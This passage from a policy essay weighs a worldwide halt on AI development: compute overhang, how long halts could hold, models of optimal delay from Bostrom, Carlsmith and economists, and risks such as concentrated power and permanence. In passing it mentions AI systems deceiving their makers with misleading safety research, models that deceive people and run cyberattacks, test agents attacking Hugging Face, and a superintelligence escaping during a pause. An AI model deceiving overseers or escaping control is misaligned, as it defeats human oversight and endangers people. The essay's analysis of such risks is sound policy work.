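A common objection to a pause is that it would create an "overhang" of unused chips and methods, causing a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with far more compute than anyone has used before. Capabilities then rise extremely fast until they return to their earlier trend, and society has less time to adapt to each new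 level than it would without the ban.

The jump could be large. At Gan's rate of growth, there would be about 1,000 times as much compute after five years. Better algorithms would multiply the effect if research had continued.

The same essay looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. This raises some doubt, but probably not strong doubt, since few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input that can keep accumulating while the technology itself does not advance. A better objection is that companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, which Gan's model leaves out. Demand for chips to run existing models would still support some growth.

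Governments can also limit the overhang directly by capping chip production. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan uses tradable limits on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. Over five years, compute would grow 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Stopping production completely would keep new chips from piling up and would also deal with the problem Gan identifies. Governments could then raise the limit on training in stages, although a pause that collapsed would not end so gradually.

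A cap on chips doesn't stop training methods from improving, so the limit on training would have to tighten as they did. Carlsmith thinks a treaty could plan for this from the start, but the limit can only fall so far. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, that allowance would have to shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years, or after about 14 months if it fell tenfold a year. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

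### Months, years or decades

The table gives rough durations for halts of increasing strictness. They combine the catch-up calculation with estimates from Gan and from Scher and colleagues.

| What the halt covers | How long it might hold | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| One country stops alone | 6 to 12 months | A rival that is closer behind than it seems |
| Major powers limit training compute, but research continues | 1 to 4 years | AI that automates research, or a large hidden cluster |
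| They also restrict research and cap chip production | Perhaps 5 years or more | Secret research, or a sudden discovery |
| They also dismantle existing chips and factories | Possibly decades | A breakthrough that needs little compute |

The last row is based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They don't propose going that far, because it would also end most of the useful work that existing models do.

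Carlsmith guesses that by controlling compute, a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps for much longer. He thinks a pause of decades could fail because research is hard to police. If the compute needed to build dangerous AI is now falling tenfold a year, even a pause of a few years would have to slow research considerably or leave outsiders with well under 1% of the leader's compute.

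Secret research could also end an agreement before anyone caught up. Carlsmith worries that if governments cannot check each other's research, each will assume the others are continuing and will continue in secret itself. All would then expect the limit on compute to fail eventually, which gives them a reason to leave early or never join. Restricting research may therefore be necessary even for a pause of a few years. The next question is whether a delay of about that length would do more good than harm.

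## What delay gains and what it costs

In a perfect halt, every country stops at once, nobody cheats, and governments restart development as soon as it is wise. Even then, people go without whatever safe superintelligence would have given them and stay exposed to the dangers it would have removed. The halt is worth these drawbacks only if someone uses the time well.

### What the time would be for

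The usual argument for delay is that it gives alignment research more time. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard and people have to solve it without AI's help, the halt may need to be very long. He emphasizes automating the research because AI systems could do far more work in the same period.

A halt designed for automated safety research would have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of compute. It would also rely on AI systems that may have the flaws they are studying, and an AI that deceives its makers could also produce misleading safety research. Carlsmith still thinks developers have a good enough chance of making such systems safe that automated safety research is the best use of the time gained by a halt.

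Yudkowsky and Soares think that even today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve alignment, so society should first enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they have in mind a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses".

This plan would take decades. Even if scientists already knew how to engineer such a child, one conceived in 2027 would not turn 20 until around 2048. Carlsmith expects any enhancement of biological brains to take more than ten years, even with help from AI, and he notes that enhanced people, like misaligned AI, might seek power. The plan also depends on heritable gene editing, which many countries forbid. It would require such a long halt that governments would probably have to dismantle most of the world's AI chips to sustain it.

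Brain emulation might be faster. An emulation is a computer model of a person's brain that keeps the person's abilities and motives, and many copies of it could run at high speed. But Carlsmith thinks the technology is far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. Legislatures need more time than they are getting. The EU's AI Act took over three years to go from first proposal to entering into force, while a frontier company may train a new model every few months. Carlsmith says people could also use the time to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, though he thinks never building it would be a serious mistake.

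### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei writes that he saw no point in a pause in 2023 because studying that year's weak models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes the extra year or two he now hopes for could greatly reduce the risk.

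The same reasoning can also count against stopping now. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026. They would learn a lot in the early years of a halt and then run out of useful experiments.

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the system they are worried about, because researchers can then test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that system exists and pausing just before launching it.

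This would be a good argument for a late pause if it were as reliable as an early one. But someone has to recognise the right moment, and developers could easily miss it if, as Karnofsky expects, there is no obvious last step. Bostrom's plan also requires them to keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and no company had released them for that purpose. Carlsmith gives another reason to stop earlier. Stronger AI may make biological attacks easier, and so make the world more dangerous during a late pause.

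Conditional approval would avoid staking everything on one moment, because it would leave time for safety research at every generation of models.

### When to stop waiting

Research eventually gets slower or runs out of problems it can solve, while the costs of waiting continue. Let *r*(*T*) be the risk of catastrophe if people launch superintelligence after *T* years. Let *h* be the background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes, and suppose it stays constant. Then

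chance of success = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Differentiating with respect to *T* shows that the chance of success is still rising, so waiting still pays, as long as

yearly fall in *r* > *h*(1 − *r*).

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the safety gained exceeds the chance that some other disaster strikes during that year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* used much the same rule.

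If *r* starts at 20% and shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year, it falls by about two percentage points in the first year and by less in each later year. How long to wait then depends on *h*, for which there are at least three candidates.

- Carlsmith puts the risk to civilisation from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. He rounded this up from an estimate of about 6% by the philosopher Toby Ord.
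- For an individual, Carlsmith uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year.
- Bostrom uses 2.5% for an individual, because he assumes that the average person has 40 years left.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of success, launching at once | Chance of success, after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilisation) | About 30 years | 1% | 80% | 96% |
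| 0.75% (individual, Carlsmith) | About 10.5 years | 7% | 80% | 86% |
| 2.5% (individual, Bostrom) | None | 20% | 80% | 80% |

A 30-year delay is best for civilisation, but not for the people living through it. With a background risk of 0.75%, someone alive today would have a 79% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, slightly less than with an immediate launch.

A delay of a few years causes much less conflict between civilisation's interests and an individual's. A three-year delay, which a limit on compute might achieve, would raise civilisation's chance of success from 80% to 85%. It would raise an individual's chance from 80% to 83% on Carlsmith's figure, or lower it to 79% on Bostrom's. In this example, the gains from a short halt therefore outweigh the losses, whichever figure is right.

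That conclusion depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If *r* shrinks at a constant rate *k*, waiting stops helping once *r* falls to *h*/(*h* + *k*). The next table keeps the starting risk at 20% and varies *k*.

| Rate at which the risk shrinks | Best delay if *h* = 0.1% | If *h* = 0.75% | If *h* = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 79 years | None | None |
| 10% a year | 30 years | 10.5 years | None |
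| 30% a year | 14 years | 7 years | 3 years |

When research makes little progress, civilisation should wait a very long time, but an individual who cares only about personal survival should not wait at all. A three-year halt would then raise civilisation's chances by less than half a percentage point and could lower an individual's chance of survival by as much as five points.

Nobody has measured *k*, the rate at which research reduces the risk, and people who disagree about a halt may be disagreeing about its value. Amodei, for instance, seems to expect rapid progress. Research would have to reduce the risk at a rate of about 35% a year to halve it in two years. At a rate of 10% a year, a 20% risk would fall only to about 16% in that time.

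The starting risk affects how long to delay, but not the level of risk at which to launch. If *r* started at 95% in the first example, every delay would be about 16 years longer.

This also helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are so willing to wait. If a launch is 99% likely to kill everyone, *h*(1 − *r*) is close to zero, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing. Even very slow progress, for example through enhanced human researchers, would then be worth waiting for.

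The rule also supports Carlsmith's doubts about demanding near-certainty of safety before anyone proceeds. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research reduces AI risk by only 3% a year, the rule favours launching once AI risk has fallen to about 3%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

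Bostrom's paper analyzes the same trade-off in much more detail, but only for people who already exist. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because without it everyone now alive will eventually die of something else.

He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The average remaining life would then be 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

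(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The startling first figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing.

Bostrom then supposes people can wait while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table lists some of the delays that maximise life expectancy.

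| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter in the paper's online discussion rebuilt the model and found the error, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction. The formula also gives a delay of eight months in the case where the simpler rule gave none. This is partly because Bostrom counts the years people live before the launch and assumes they still die, though rarely, after it. He also applies the 10% cut once a year, which is slightly faster than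 the continuous rate used above.

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, so there is little reason to keep waiting. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom next adds three complications cumulatively. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and values each extra year of life slightly less than the one before. The table shows the results if research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

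| Version of the model | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years |
| And each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes makes people in the model very cautious. In the last version, someone who faces a starting risk of 50% waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

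The "safety windfall" comes from a more elaborate version of the model, in which the rate of progress in safety research changes once the system exists. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of a pause and 25% for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year, and later to 2%. The first 1.3 years of the pause therefore nearly halve the risk, while five years of work at 5% a year beforehand cut it by less than a quarter. With the system five years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

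Speeding up looks attractive because of these rates, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. He also assumes that superintelligence cannot cause a catastrophe until people launch it. The case for speed would be weaker if the system could escape during the pause, or if building it in a hurry left worse flaws.

Another version includes safety tests and comes closer to conditional approval. Nobody knows the true risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the results: people launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with five years to go, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the wait. The tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on a bad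 result.

### Which death rate to use

Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high, though he has not fully worked out why his own figure is so different. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years he thinks the average person has left. That would be right if the risk of dying were the same at every age, but most deaths come in old age.

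Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the average over the whole delay would move towards Bostrom's figure. If so, Bostrom overstates the harm of the short delays he is most interested in, and people concerned only with their own survival should probably wait somewhat longer than he calculates.

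### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom is struck by the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism. Bostrom replies to similar complaints in the online discussion that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth. He wanted to find out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethical view, and left the interests of future generations for separate work.

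According to the discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation is too narrow even for existing people, because counting healthy years leaves out many people's wish for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favours waiting, but replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

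They would not cancel out if people also cared about humanity continuing after them. The commenter who found the error in the table tested this by assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every other delay in the table grew by at least four years. Advice to hurry therefore depends on assuming that people give almost no weight to anyone not yet born.

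The same commenter also pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second policy monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might be wrong for other reasons, including the inequality it would create between those who died and those who lived. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that higher life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch.

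Another commenter worried that people who followed Bostrom's advice would never launch. If the best delay is three years today, the same calculation next year might again give three years. That doesn't happen in these models, because the risk keeps falling while the level of risk at which to launch stays the same. Real governments could still keep postponing the launch. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay.

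### Two economic models

Economists have studied similar trade-offs with income in place of lifespan. Charles Jones of Stanford University, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs. Society chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*g*/*δ* > *v*,

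where *g* is the growth rate with AI, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets growth at 10% a year, the risk at 1% and the present value of *v* at about 6. The left side is then 10, so society should start running the AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

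How soon that happens depends heavily on a fairly technical assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and society has taken about a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a risk of about 4%.

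If AI also saves lives, people should accept much more risk, as Bostrom notes in summarising Jones's paper. A rich person may have little use for another car but still want another healthy decade. Much of the economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends on whether AI would bring longer lives or mainly greater wealth.

Jones's model includes no safety research, so society gains nothing by waiting to start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, gives a reason to wait. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster through misuse, and society learns over time how likely that is. Firms that have adopted it may be unable to go back to the old technology after a disaster. Society should therefore adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as time passes without a disaster.

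They find, surprisingly, that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because a more productive technology can also do more harm. They also find that firms adopt it too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough, because a disaster would be worse in some sectors than in others.

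The value of waiting in this model depends on learning about the danger while adoption is still limited. That could well be possible for misuse, which people can observe on a small scale. It is less clear for superintelligence, since the objection to an early halt is that researchers may have to build stronger models to learn enough about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman also describe disasters that leave society able to respond, which extinction would not.

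### What people would go without

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI eventually prevented half of today's 62 million yearly deaths, and nothing else would have prevented them in the meantime, each year of delay would result in roughly 31 million more deaths.

A year's delay moves every later cure back by a year, however long each one takes to test and distribute. The years needed to bring new medicines to patients are therefore not a reason to think a short delay would do little harm. A better objection is that the estimate includes cures that other research would have found without superintelligence.

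People discussing Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether these deaths would count as harm. One called slower medical progress a "forgone benefit", since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Another answered that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because it forcibly stops people who are trying to help. The second comparison is closer to what a ban does, but it assumes that the surgeon endangers only the patient. Governments regularly forbid treatments that could harm other people, and transformative AI might kill everyone.

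Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence. A halt could leave existing models in use and allow "tool AI", such as systems that design drugs but cannot plan or act on their own, although Carlsmith's doubts about how much it could replace still apply. Commenters complained that Bostrom's paper mostly compares superintelligence with a future in which medicine changes little. He does consider a breakthrough against ageing that arrives without superintelligence, and agrees that it could justify a much longer wait. In his example, if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they might reasonably postpone the launch for 50 years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

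Narrower AI can lengthen or shorten the best delay by changing the background risk. In the first worked example, if better medicine reduced an individual's yearly risk of death from 0.75% to 0.5%, the individual's best delay would rise from 10.5 years to about 14. If existing AI made it easier to engineer pandemics, raising civilisation's yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, civilisation's best delay would fall from 30 years to about 14. A good halt would therefore speed up medical uses of AI and restrict uses that help people make weapons.

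The rule also assumes that a successful launch removes all the background risk, but Carlsmith expects the years after safe superintelligence to remain dangerous in other ways. If the launch removed only half the background risk, delay would add less risk, and the best wait would be longer.

### Who bears the cost

People differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years with little danger of dying, while many 85-year-olds cannot. People who are old, seriously ill or very poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so Bostrom expects an earlier date to be better for them. If policymakers give extra weight to whoever is worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, he thinks the best delay becomes shorter.

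Bostrom argues that old age seems less worth prolonging because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He is answering the objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

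This argument works only if the old, the sick and the poor would receive the treatments. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom's calculations give everyone the longer life, although rich people or rich countries might keep it for themselves. A poor person would then bear the full risk of the launch but get little of the benefit. By the simple life-expectancy test, someone who would live 40 more years without the treatment should accept a risk of up to 97% if they were certain to receive it, but only about 77% if they had a one-in-ten chance. With no chance of receiving it, they should accept no added risk.

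A government could make a halt easier to justify by spending more on medicine while it lasts, especially for people who may not live to see it end. Before allowing a launch, it could guarantee wide access to new treatments, which would make the risk easier to justify.

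## Harms that the restriction itself could do

Enforcing a halt would require laws, inspectors and someone with the power to punish violators, and these could do harm beyond the delay itself. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Most of them fall under four objections: a halt could concentrate power, help authoritarian states, become permanent, or be so badly designed that it made matters worse.

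### Concentrated power

1. A worldwide halt works only if someone can make every state keep to it, including the most powerful.
2. That would take one dominant state, a single joint AI project, or surveillance that reaches into laboratories everywhere.
3. Whoever controlled such a system could use it for other purposes, and advanced AI could make them very hard to remove.
4. So a halt meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another.

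Carlsmith broadly favours restraint, but this harm worries him most. He is less worried about national regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but neither makes the products it regulates, and many companies compete under both. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to approve a model without controlling one itself.

Bostrom is more worried about national rules. He thinks a government moratorium would raise the risk of a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes unlawful power. An exemption for national security would make this worse, because the most advanced AI work would move into the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it.

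Keeping the regulator separate from the developers is harder between rival countries. The United States and China would struggle to find an evaluator that both trusted with their secrets. They could avoid this by pooling their secrets in one project, but then the people who decided whether to proceed would also control the most powerful AI in the world. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose the halt on everyone else. Carlsmith finds this especially worrying when the country's strength comes from AI, even if it is a democracy.

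The surveillance a halt needs depends on what it covers. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, but AI chips have many uses, so inspectors have to check what their owners do with them. A limit on large training runs mainly affects the owners of large data centres. A ban on research affects anyone with an idea and a few chips, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to enforce it with confidence would be much more frightening. Yet even a halt of a few years may need some restriction on research.

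The main reply is that unrestricted AI also concentrates power. A company or government that built superintelligence first might gain power that nobody else could check. A halt would prevent any country from suddenly seeking military supremacy, so even governments that doubt the danger of misalignment would have a reason to join. It would also give courts and legislatures more time to adapt.

Carlsmith accepts much of this reply but warns that more time may not help. Safety research rarely goes backwards, but power can become more concentrated during a pause. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of UnHerd, Bostrom said governments could already collect huge numbers of private messages but had lacked the staff to read them. AI could work out what each citizen thinks of the government. A halt that left existing models in use would not stop this. Karnofsky, quoted in *Quotes*, a collection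 of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, fears both AI takeover and "the wrong humans taking over the world", and thinks reducing one danger can increase the other.

The objection is strongest against a halt that one dominant state imposes or that depends on a single merged project, and much weaker against national licensing or a chip agreement between rivals that monitor each other. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. These safeguards could restrain a treaty organisation that relies on its members for money and inspectors, but they would do little to restrain a state with overwhelming military power, which could ignore the expiry date.

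### Ceded advantage

1. Democracies lead in AI and control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.
2. A restriction would slow them more than their authoritarian rivals, or give those rivals time to catch up.
3. A state far enough ahead in AI could gain lasting military and economic dominance.
4. So a restriction could lead to permanent authoritarian rule over much of the world.

The race argument holds that countries won't stop, but a pause could also do harm if some of them do. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the present situation is unusually favourable. Several private companies share the lead, and democratic legislatures have power over most of the supply chain. If the United States stopped alone, he expects chips, money and researchers to move somewhere beyond the reach of democratic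 politics. One country that refused to join a treaty could become a haven for the whole industry.

A treaty could meet part of this objection by holding every country at its current level of AI development. Carlsmith thinks this is possible in principle but doubts the leader would keep its whole lead. Its rivals would have more time to catch up, and any shared process for approving models could reveal the leader's methods.

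Some advocates of restraint dismiss the objection because they think extinction is far worse than dictatorship, or because they doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks both dismissals are too quick. On a rough calculation, if research cuts a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth each year, a three-year halt lowers that risk by about five percentage points. If permanent authoritarian rule would be as bad as extinction, the halt is worthwhile only if it adds less than five points to the chance of such rule. If authoritarian rule would be half as bad, the limit is ten points. A short mutual halt could plausibly stay within these limits, but a long halt by democracies alone might not. It would also reduce the risk of extinction by much less, since other countries would go on building.

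Bostrom suggests one way to limit the loss. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. A legislature could also enact a halt that took effect only after named rivals had adopted an equivalent one.

Leicht doubts that politicians would wait for a treaty. He expects that once a majority in Congress was ready to pass a domestic halt, it would do so before the next election and promise an international agreement later. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill gives this view some support, since it does not make either the ban or the pause depend on such an agreement.

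### Permanence

1. A temporary halt ends only when someone decides to end it, or allows it to lapse.
2. Ending it will usually look more dangerous than extending it.
3. So a temporary halt is likely to become an indefinite one.
4. As AI gets cheaper to build, only a global police state could keep an indefinite halt going.

The harms that a restriction could itself do were a central issue in a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

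Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10–50% chance that society will adopt open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He points out that some past moratoriums ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, while others led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

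Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default. Many people fear that an AI could hide its aims, and he doubts that anyone could prove a new system safe within decades. Ending the pause would also look more alarming every year as the overhang grew. People who feared for their jobs might defend the pause too.

Bostrom adds that the people in charge may procrastinate, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Competition would normally end the delay, but a world body with wide discretion over timing would have no competitors.

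Barnett concludes that keeping up a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he is uncertain. His argument relies on the falling cost of training AI. He estimates that people could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which is also the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has historically halved every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips 1,000% more expensive might gain only a decade, and better algorithms would make training cheaper still. Any country that defected could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. Barnett also fears that the habits of a police state would outlast it.

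Nora Belrose reaches a similar conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thinks a worldwide pause is very unlikely, and that enforcing one would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

Bostrom worries that fear of AI could go too far. In the interview with Read, he said there was a small but growing chance of a "permafrost", in which the technology became so stigmatised that nobody ever developed advanced AI. He still wanted people to be slightly more concerned than they were in 2023, but no more than that.

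Heninger, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, expects a much less dramatic outcome, in which regulation stifles one industry and the rest of society carries on. The American economy kept growing after nuclear power stalled, though someone who learned in 1978 that the stall was coming might have predicted a war or a police state. Heninger also expects money and talent to leave AI for other industries during a long halt, which would slow the improvement in algorithms that worries Barnett.

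Another reply, from a commenter on Barnett's essay, was that even if a lasting halt did require totalitarian rule, most states would give up the halt rather than accept such rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so totalitarian government is not a far-fetched danger. That is true, but none of those governments came to power to enforce a ban on a technology.

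Heninger and Barnett disagree mainly about how much cheating a halt can withstand. Ordinary enforcement may not be enough if one hidden project could cause a global disaster. But a police state is necessary only if the halt must continue no matter what. If the halt became too hard to enforce, it would more likely collapse, which would be dangerous for a different reason.

Governments might have to choose between more surveillance and a weaker halt sooner than Barnett suggests, because within a few years better algorithms could make even a single chip too dangerous to leave unmonitored. A treaty should settle this choice in advance. It could list the kinds of surveillance its members will never use, such as monitoring people's home computers, and provide for loosening the halt if milder surveillance could not enforce it. This would probably shorten the halt, but the treaty would not authorize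 a police state.

The risk that a restriction becomes permanent depends on its kind. If a single developer uses its lead to pause, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks this is especially so if it comes from a mass movement against AI rather than from officials dealing with a practical problem. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere else.

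Sunset clauses are the most obvious safeguard, but their record is mixed. Many of the surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause ends a rule only if its supporters fail to win another vote, and it can end a halt on AI development at a bad time.

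Lawmakers can instead set in advance the conditions for ending a halt. The superintelligence statement quoted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office asks for scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't define either condition or name anyone to decide when they have been met. A better condition would name the tests, the people who judge the results and a deadline for their decision. It would also need regular review, since tests written for the models of 2026 may be useless for those of 2030. As Carlsmith warns, a demand for formal proof of safety could prolong a halt long after it had stopped being useful.

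### Bad design

1. Any real restriction will come from a coalition whose members want different things.
2. Careful developers will obey it, while reckless ones find loopholes, move abroad or work in secret.
3. So it will cost a lot and prevent little.
4. Voters will then turn against all regulation of AI, including the rules that work.

Leicht thinks an American pause could pass only with the support of people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. They outnumber those who worry about catastrophe, so they would win most of the arguments over the law's details. The result might slow the release of AI products but leave companies free to develop and use stronger models internally.

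*AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that companies would exploit the legal definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that uses them more efficiently. It also expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, while safety researchers who obeyed the law might have to wait for official permission to run experiments.

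The objection is a good one against voluntary promises, which bind only those willing to make them, and against national rules when capable developers remain abroad. It is weaker against limits on chips, because reckless developers need chips as much as careful ones do. Carlsmith expects a serious ban within one country to deter most people there, and notes that governments already prohibit some research on biological and chemical weapons. A worldwide agreement that also covered armed forces would close more gaps, though MIRI's draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites.

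The predicted backlash is harder to judge. Leicht reports that Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre moratorium within hours of its introduction in March 2026, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht argued that radical proposals help a movement only if moderates want a gentler version of the same thing, and he saw no such moderates. By November, however, Amodei had proposed a law to moderate the pace of the whole industry. The moratorium bill probably had little influence on his proposal, since he gave other reasons for it, but the bill evidently did not make milder restrictions impossible to discuss.

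Bostrom also warns that the public may stop listening if people call for a pause, nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause is a partial test. Laboratories ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet support for restrictions has grown since. An actual halt that seemed pointless might do more damage to that support, because people would have made sacrifices for it.

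Critics of a pause have suggested narrower measures. Barnett is sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems. Leicht would start with safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build independent auditing, and legislate only against the problems the auditors find. This would reduce the risk of a rule that targets the wrong problem. But he expects the work to take months to years, and if AI is already speeding up its own development, the auditors may identify the problem too late. Bostrom thinks conditional approval may in theory be better than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough standards.

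### A halt that only a unanimous vote can lift

Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations agree to a halt, and inspections prevent anyone from building transformative AI. The halt ends only if every member votes to end it.

A restriction that binds reckless developers as firmly as careful ones avoids the worst problems of bad design. It also prevents any country from using the halt to overtake the others in AI, although the leaders cannot extend their lead.

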